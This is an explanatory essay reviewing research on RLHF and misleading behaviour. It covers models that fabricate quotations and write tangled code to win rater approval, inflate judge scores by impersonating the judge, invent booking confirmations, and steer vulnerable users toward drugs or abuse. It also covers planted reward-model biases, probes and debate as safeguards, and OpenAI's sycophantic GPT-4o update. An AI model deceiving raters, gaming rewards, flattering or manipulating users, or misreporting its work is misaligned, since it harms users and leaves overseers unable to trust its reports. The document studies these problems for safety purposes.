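Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval, then paid people to judge the outputs. The raters approved more outputs than they had before the training, but hardly any more were correct. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented this as evidence that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead its judges even when no developer wants it to. Other researchers later examined the code and found that part of the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

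### Three minutes to judge an answer

In the reading comprehension task, each question came with two possible answers and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Raters could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it in full, so raters could only skim or search it. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

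In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Raters could run the program on their own test cases. The dataset had about 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 readers through the freelance site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. Raters earned more for correct decisions ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task), and nobody told them whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

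These raters judged the model's answers, but their judgments were not used as the reward in training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on earlier human judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually write only two or three simple tests.

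| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The 24.1% and 18.3% increases in false approval reported in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to approve a wrong output.

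Correctness barely changed. In the run with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, so the rating gap widened by about 11 points. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in that rate can't come from the model learning to answer the easy questions correctly.

Careless rating doesn't seem to explain the increase in errors either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

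### How the wrong answers won approval

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one answer about whether open-access publishing would bring publishers more money, the trained model supplied what looked like long quotations full of economic estimates. The rater agreed with its wrong choice and mentioned the statistics. In other answers, the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, which could fool even a rater who checked them.

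The trained model also argued more consistently. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Its faulty reasoning about causes was easier to spot than the trained model's.

In the programming task, raters wrote three to five tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of them, whereas wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. The trained model also divided its programs into fewer functions and wrote more tangled logic, so raters could not follow the code and relied on tests. In one pair of wrong programs, only the trained model's passed all of the rater's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3%.

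Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built one to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between true and false answers to a simple question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, and looked for the same difference while it wrote code. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores about 50%. On the model trained by RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour, which a probe can detect, while this model had become better at producing code that looked right.

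### The missing passage

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward and found that the reward model had never received the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not check quotations. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which they estimate was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

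A model in that position can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly. The copies that Fluri and colleagues trained this way chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text clearly mattered, but the original pattern also depended on the older model, the prompts, or both.

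Wen and colleagues said the limits were deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. This argument has some merit, given that their raters had three minutes. But the paper never mentions the limits, and a rater who can search a passage is much better able to judge an answer than a reward model that has never seen it.

Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they reversed the result in only one of the three runs. The task-specific reward model had also never seen the passages, so the same objection applies to that run. The programming run looks sounder because its reward ran each program against two real tests, although about 35% of its prompts were cut short and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. The raters' tests were new to the model, and its wrong programs still passed them. This is reasonable evidence that a model trained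 against a weak check can also get wrong answers past the people the check was meant to imitate.

### What the rater cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show mathematically why missing information can have this effect. In their theory, the model knows everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and rates what probably happened. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF trains the model to maximise this apparent value instead of the true one. The rater can err in two directions:

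overestimation = apparent value − true value, or zero if that is negative

underestimation = true value − apparent value, or zero if that is negative

A model shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference model, if raters overestimate it more on average and its apparent value is higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less on average and its true value is lower. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but sacrifices too much true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

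One of their examples, with some numbers filled in, shows both problems. An AI assistant has installed the programming language Python and may also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The user gains 5 points if the installation succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails, and 80% of attempts succeed. The normal log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt at all. The assistant can instead print a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, which subtracts 1 point.

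| Assistant's choice | True value | Apparent value if a silent log makes the user 90% sure of success | Apparent value if the user is only 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Install with the long log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The normal installation is best for the user, with a true value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. But a trusting user gives a silent log 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Doing nothing always produces a silent log, while a real attempt sometimes produces a visible error, so training on this user's ratings favours doing nothing, which is deceptive inflation. A suspicious user gives a silent log only 1.5 points, and training then favours the long log, which is overjustification.

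Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose the model that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best model. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the RLHF model. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the RLHF model must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

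If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters either approve or reject each answer, then the theory's average overestimation is the share of answers that raters wrongly approve, and its average underestimation is the share they wrongly reject. These shares are the two parts of the rating gap. By the theory's definition, Wen and colleagues' trained models showed deceptive inflation compared with the same models before training.

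Lang and colleagues use a broad notion of deception. Unlike the definition by Ward and colleagues discussed earlier, it doesn't depend on whether a model intends to mislead or on what it believes.

They also gave the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and what the rater would infer from it. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training led to the wrong action every time, while the adjusted version led to the best action in three, one of them by luck. A real developer would have to know what each rater believes about everything they can't see, which seems difficult. Even that is sometimes not enough, because two different sets of preferences can produce identical ratings.

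### When the raters are right

Training can go wrong even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose half of a model's recipes are clear and recommend a particular brand of olive oil, while the other half are muddled and recommend no brand. Raters who care only about cooking will choose the clear recipes. Because the data doesn't include their reasons, a reward model can fit their choices equally well by rewarding clarity or by rewarding mentions of the brand. Training on its scores may then increase both.

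Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built a model of this kind. They trained it to respond to prompts containing "can you" with a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poorer answer that didn't mention "AI" the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing one did.

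When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it was not responding to the word itself. The figures for human raters were 36.05% and 1.31%, almost the same pattern as GPT-4.1 had shown in the main experiment.

The reward model still scored answers containing the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. RLHF against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. The answers also improved, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

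Hahm and colleagues then tested nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and Tesla, and a drive for self-preservation. Here they used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. All nine biases became more common.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar, but picking the best of several answers still made the keyword more common. Selecting for quality has this effect when the better answers tend to contain the keyword. Suppose 45.4% of a model's answers contain it and these are always the better ones. The best of four answers will lack the keyword only if all four do, which happens 0.546⁴, or about 9%, of the time, so the keyword appears in 91% of the selected answers. Hahm and colleagues measured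 81.6% in a version with that starting rate and no trigger phrase, using a reward model trained on their own data.

Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, the keyword rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of answers to choose from grew from one to 16. The rate did not rise when there was no real difference in quality.

The bias can also spread to other models through training data. Hahm and colleagues trained two other models, which had no such link between bias and quality, on comparisons of the biased model's answers. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, the effect appeared even when only 5% of the comparisons in a dataset linked the keyword to quality.

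They also tried reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. Two of these kept the keyword rate to 59% and 67%, but the answers improved much less, beating the original model's answers only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the keyword rate reached 100% and the answers won more than 90% of the time. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. Their detector looks for prompts whose answers form two separate clusters, one with higher rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but its false-positive rate of 56% is too high for practical use.

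The main limitation is that the researchers created the link between bias and quality themselves. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard training produces such a link. They cite a finding that reward models trained on data about truthfulness can show political bias, which suggests that standard training might. Someone who wanted to promote a product could also plant the link in a developer's training data.

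### Price, intent and deception in the two experiments

The artificial-price test suits Wen and colleagues' experiment well, because gold labels show that approval rose without a matching rise in quality. The ratings in *Alignment Tampering*, where the better answer usually won, would pass the test. The nearest market equivalent is a benchmark that people misread even though it was computed from trades at fair prices. The error is in what the reward model inferred from the ratings, so a developer has to look for it there.

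In a rough comparison of paired answers with similar content, the reward model gave those with the keyword an average of 5.84 points and those without it 5.23. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 0.61-point lead implies that a rater would choose the keyword version about 65% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose rankings had trained the reward model, chose it in about 21% of similar pairs.

Wen and colleagues came close to applying the but-for test for intent to training. They also trained models on gold labels, and these became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the difference. That does not show that a model planned to mislead anyone, and the probe found no sign of such planning. The copies that always chose the same letter probably had no view about which answer was correct. Arguing for an answer without believing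 it meets one condition of Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, but someone would still have to show that the model invented its quotations in order to convince the rater.

The model in Hahm and colleagues' experiment does not need an aim or even awareness that it is in training. The only clear intent belongs to whoever planted the bias. If an advertiser planted it, investigators could look for messages and payments, much as prosecutors did with Phillips.

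Whether anyone was deceived depends on the output. An invented quotation is a false statement, so a test for deception should catch it. A tangled program makes no claim and does pass the rater's tests, but the rater draws the wrong conclusion from them. A good recipe that recommends a brand may be entirely true. The harm appears only across thousands of recipes, when every user gets the same recommendation and nobody has chosen to advertise.

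### More time, more skill and newer models

Wen and colleagues' experiment can be criticized for giving raters too little time, only three minutes, and for using freelance readers rather than experts. The researchers reply that much real feedback is worse, since it often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on a comparison. This is a fair point about current practice, but they did not vary the time or the raters' skill, so their results cannot show how much a patient specialist would have caught.

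The models were also small and are now old. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about newer ones in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which tests whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the explanations didn't help much.

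For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters. They took wrong answers to school mathematics problems that these raters had accepted as correct when shown no explanation, then added explanations. When the explanations came from a model trained only on examples of good answers, the raters caught 71.7% of the errors. After the same model was trained further on preferences, they caught 60.2%. The further training also made the model far more accurate overall, unlike the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Explanations from more accurate models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, tended to expose errors less well than those from weaker models.

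Some of this may be because a strong model's remaining errors are subtle. Zhu and colleagues adjust for whether a rater could judge the answer without the explanation, but this only partly solves the problem. Comparing several solutions to the same mathematics problem helped, and so did adding facts from an outside check, presumably because both gave the rater information missing from the original explanation. Rewriting explanations in a different style did not help.

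*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect on wording. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test based on a marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common.

None of these studies repeats Wen and colleagues' whole experiment, with timed human raters and gold labels before and after RLHF, on a recent model. The nearest attempt, by Fluri and colleagues, used no human raters and got the opposite result once the model had the full passage. The clearest reproduction on a newer and much more capable model replaces the human raters with an AI judge.

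### Rewarding a critic for finding errors

In August 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports that the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

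They tested debate as a remedy. After the model answers, a second copy of it criticises the answer, and the judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the answer, the answerer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains whatever the answerer loses. Debate therefore adds someone who gains from finding an error, which human raters lacked in the earlier comparison with markets.

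With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only modestly higher than the 72.6% reached without debate and below the 77.3% reached by a model trained on gold labels. Lasting accuracy probably matters more than a higher peak, because a developer without gold labels cannot tell when to stop training.

A trader who bets against a price may also spread false rumours about it, and the critic learned to do something similar. With no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the answerer of misreading the problem. Letting the answerer reply made the judge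 more reliable. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and co-authors, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

Honest criticism was hard to teach. Kenton and colleagues used gold labels to train a critic, which learned to recognise wrong answers accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. In the main experiment, telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded only for winning.

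Debate has not yet been used to protect a human judge in this kind of training, and mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for it because a critic can point to the faulty step. A critic of advice on whether to leave an office job for nursing has no such step to point to, and the critic's objections could be as slanted as the advice.

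## Chatbots that targeted the users easiest to mislead

A model trained on paid raters' approval usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot may have much more information about its users, because some products keep notes from earlier conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated user feedback. The chatbots learned to give harmful advice to the users who would reward it, while treating everyone else much as before. This targeting is relevant to intent, because harmful advice given by mistake would not normally go only to the people who approve of it.

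### Thumbs up from simulated users

People who use a chatbot normally rate one answer at a time, but standard RLHF needs comparisons between answers. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples marked good or bad. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. Training made the model more likely to answer as it had in the top conversations and less likely to answer as it had in the bottom ones. The next round began with the updated model.

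In one of the four settings, users asked the model to book a restaurant, hotel, flight or event. The booking software always failed, but users could not see the error message and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to invent confirmations, and told one couple that it had reserved them a rooftop table for their anniversary. The artificial-price test would easily catch this, because the average rating rose from 2.9 to 8.3 without a single successful booking.

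In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. Those who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the model learned to play down the risks. On political questions, it learned to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe, including that violence was necessary. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted permission to drink, steal or go back to drugs.

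These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also found them in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama 3 8B. Some spread to new situations. For example, the model trained only on risky decisions also lied about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people in therapy would presumably rate difficult but useful advice above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings when the model endorsed the harmful choice they were leaning towards, while the other users gave high ratings to sound advice. Nobody told the model which group a user belonged to, but it could read notes describing the user's character, for example as independent or easily convinced by the chatbot.

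Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to answer the other 98% appropriately. The researchers report in a blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that vulnerable users received almost as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common.

The average ratings show why training favoured this split. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming 2% of users are vulnerable.

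| Model | Rating from vulnerable users | Rating from other users | Average with 2% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on vulnerable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Only the few vulnerable users would like a model that gave everyone harmful advice, so its average would collapse. A model that can tell the groups apart avoids that loss. The table also shows that a developer would notice little. The average rose by 0.39 points, and only about 0.04 of that came from the vulnerable users. A rating gap calculated over all users would hardly move either, because 2% of users can add at most two percentage points to it. A developer would have to calculate the gap separately for each kind of user, which requires knowing what kinds to look for.

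A rough calculation from the same ratings shows how sure a model has to be before harmful advice pays. Switching from the original answers to manipulative ones gains 4.31 points with a vulnerable user and loses 5.37 points with anyone else. If p is the probability that the user is vulnerable, the switch pays when:

4.31 × p > 5.37 × (1 − p), or p > 55%

If 20 in every 1,000 users are vulnerable, a clue has to be very reliable to justify that much confidence. Even if all 20 showed it, no more than about 16 of the other 980 could. The notes in the main experiment contained clues this reliable because the researchers had put them there.

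Follow-up experiments tested less obvious clues, with vulnerable users making up half the population. In one, the notes revealed only a favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use this difference even faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility. The two hardest versions had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model relied largely on their replies. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who received bad advice when the model mistook them for vulnerable users.

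The blog post argues that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. A model can discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Likewise, if 2% of a service's 50 million users were vulnerable, there would be a million of them to learn from.

### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem or argument becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. The third measures how often at least one of the model's 25 completions of an unfinished sentence is toxic.

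| Therapy model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety examples added to training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original model. The tests contain no notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them prompts the harmful behaviour. A reader of the blog post suggested including each user's stored notes in such tests. One of the researchers replied that this would probably catch some but not all of the harm.

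The result in the last row of the table is more worrying. Here the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour about as much as before, but it looked much safer on all three tests.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. This reduced but did not eliminate the harm in therapy conversations, even though the filter eventually rejected nearly all of those conversations. The researchers think the chatbot learned from the borderline cases that got through. If a slightly indulgent answer is regularly rewarded more than a firm one, training can make the chatbot far more indulgent than the filter would have allowed.

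With bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the model found another way to avoid bad ratings. One user wanted a weekend pass to an international film festival and had mentioned being worried about subtitles. After the booking software failed, the model replied that watching several subtitled films can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer before buying. The reply left out the failed booking, though the advice may have been good. A rule against misleading omissions, like the one in Rule 180.1, would cover this better than a rule against false statements. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compared such repairs to a game of "whack a mole", since the incentive remains after each trick disappears.

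### The but-for test on a restaurant owner

Prosecutors could infer Neil Phillips's purpose from his messages, the holiday night on which he traded, and his order to stop once the rate had passed 12.50. The therapy model left no similar messages, but its targeting of particular users, like the timing of Phillips's trades, is hard to explain unless the payoff shaped the conduct.

If a model warns most users about the danger of methamphetamine but tells those who will approve, and only them, that a small dose would help them through a hard week, a false belief about the drug doesn't explain its advice. It might if the model recommended the drug to everyone. When the researchers asked their model whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered that it never was. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, this is some evidence that the model did not believe what it told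 the vulnerable users.

A researcher can run the but-for test from Phillips's trial by removing the sign that misleading this user will be rewarded. The paper includes a pair of prompts that allows this, about Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. His history and message are the same in both, but the notes in one describe him as open to feedback about his anger, while those in the other say he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible.

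The model trained with 2% vulnerable users praised the first Mateo for admitting the harm and offered to explore its causes. It told the second Mateo that his staff and family were weak, that he should shout at them more often, and that his wife should be more submissive. The note about Mateo's trust therefore changed the model's conclusions as well as its tone.

The next step is to look for a legitimate reason for the difference, much as Phillips's jury had to consider whether he was buying rand as an investment. A good therapist might well treat an overly trusting client differently, perhaps by speaking more cautiously or urging him to seek other opinions. But excessive trust is no reason to recommend more shouting, so on this evidence the answer given to the second Mateo fails the test.

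The 75% and 20% rates in the harder experiments come from many conversations, so the difference between them is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between one pair of answers. The rates imply that at least 55 of every 75 harmful conversations with vulnerable users depended on something that distinguished those users from the others.

The experiment with colours is even better evidence of purpose. A user's gullibility could in principle affect what advice is suitable, but a preference for red over blue could not. That preference mattered only because it predicted approval for harmful advice. To confirm this, a researcher could train a second copy of the chatbot with the colours reversed. If users who liked blue then got the harmful advice, it would be very hard to deny that the advice was connected with approval.

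As with the Michigan trading agent, this doesn't show foresight, because training could have produced a simple rule such as encouraging anyone who likes red. A trader who sold heavily only when an option was about to pay would have trouble denying foresight, because people generally know why they hold an option. Other evidence is needed to show that a model foresaw the approval and acted to get it.

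### Written reasoning in place of messages

To examine the therapy model's reasoning before it answered, Williams and colleagues asked it to plan its reply in a scratchpad that the user would not see. They used a version trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable.

They again compared two versions of the same user. Pedro has been off methamphetamine for three days, can barely stay awake at work, and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot and taking its words as absolute truth, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned to make the drug sound like a necessary evil and to avoid mentioning the consequences. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it planned to remind him of the dangers and suggest other ways of coping.

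The first plan would be strong evidence against a human adviser who had written it, but most of the model's reasoning was less incriminating. The model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one prompt, the researchers stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug anyway. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because reinforcement learning (RL) had rewarded the conclusion and the model then produced arguments for it. They had not trained the model on written reasoning, so the distortion must have spread from its answers to its reasoning.

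A plan that claims to help Pedro would look like evidence for the defence if a court read it without the other plan. But Pedro's exhaustion and fear of losing his job are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain why the model recommended the drug in only one.

The scratchpads are weaker evidence than Phillips's messages. He wrote to the banker to get the trades done, so his messages were part of the conduct, whereas a model's written reasoning may have little influence on its answer. A researcher could check this by rewriting the plan and seeing whether the answer changes. The instructions also pressed the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal, because gentler instructions had produced shallow, vague reasoning. Some of the motives may be a response to that pressure.

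Asking a model for its reasoning can also change its behavior. The booking model usually invented details when it answered directly. With a scratchpad, it stopped inventing them but still did not mention the error. An investigator who added a scratchpad to find out why the model invented details would therefore stop the behavior they were investigating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, so the problem is not confined to small models from 2024. Newer models may also write down less of the relevant reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI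 has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An empty scratchpad is therefore poor evidence of innocence, as is a lack of messages from a trader who may simply have been careful.

### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network computes while it produces an answer. Courts have nothing comparable for human traders, so in principle these numbers could be better evidence of purpose than any message.

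A researcher might look inside the therapy model for a quantity that tracks how likely the user is to approve. Finding one would show only that the model had the information. A stronger test would artificially lower that quantity while leaving the notes about Mateo unchanged. If the model then stopped advising him to shout at his family, it had probably been using its prediction of his approval to choose the advice. Using the prediction this way would come close to the foresight that definitions of intent require.

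Williams and colleagues compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A probe detected the backdoor in sleeper agents very well, so the targeting may make detection easier. But whoever trained the sleeper agents knew the trigger, while a developer with real users would not know which of thousands of personal details to test.

These methods are useful but not yet reliable enough to settle a question of intent. Writing about the Anthropic team's work on 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers have had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and the company now uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey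 says the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their translations can also be wrong, and are hard to check because there is often no independent record of what the model was computing.

For now, the strongest case would combine several kinds of evidence, because each alone leaves more room for doubt. An innocent explanation would be hard to sustain if a model treated matched users differently, planned to hide the risks from one of them, and stopped when researchers suppressed its prediction of approval.

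### Users designed to be vulnerable

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers created the vulnerability that the model learned to target. When asked after the talk how to identify a vulnerable user, Carroll explained that the team had set the vulnerability through the character traits. They also made vulnerable users reward the model only when it endorsed the harmful behaviour they were considering. Real people are less consistent. Someone who gets permission to drink may give a thumbs up that night and complain furiously the next morning.

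Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including booking software that never works. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. For that, it is enough if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which seems likely. People like being agreed with, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does.

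This reply is convincing about the incentive but less convincing about the targeting. A real model would have to recognise the vulnerable minority, and judging by the calculation above, it would probably need very good clues if they made up only 2% of users. The experiments with subtler clues offer some support, but half of the users in them were vulnerable, so a wrong guess mattered much less. On the other hand, real chatbots may have months of conversation to draw on, while the simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

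The paper cites Wen and colleagues' study as supporting evidence from real people. But the model in that study had no information about individual raters, so the study could not test targeting. A closer test would compare a chatbot's answers to matched prompts like Mateo's before and after a company trained it on user feedback. The company could run this test privately, without showing any user the answers.

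Some real cases fit the pattern. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known instances of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, reported in 2023, a man died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on an app by Chai Research, which had described training its chatbots for engagement. The researchers say only that such training could have produced the replies. Without a comparison with the same chatbot's replies to less vulnerable users, nobody can tell whether it responded to his vulnerability or would have answered anyone that way. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company had trained partly on thumbs-up data, offers evidence from many more real users.

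## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users (April 2025)

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on their feedback. The incident therefore shows what approval from real users can do to a model, which experiments with simulated users could only suggest.

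### Four days in April

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and ChatGPT's memory of its users. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

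Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talk to each model before release said that the new version "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave more weight to the good test results and user feedback than to the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

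The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Behavior that earns approval in training will probably earn it again in a test that measures approval.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

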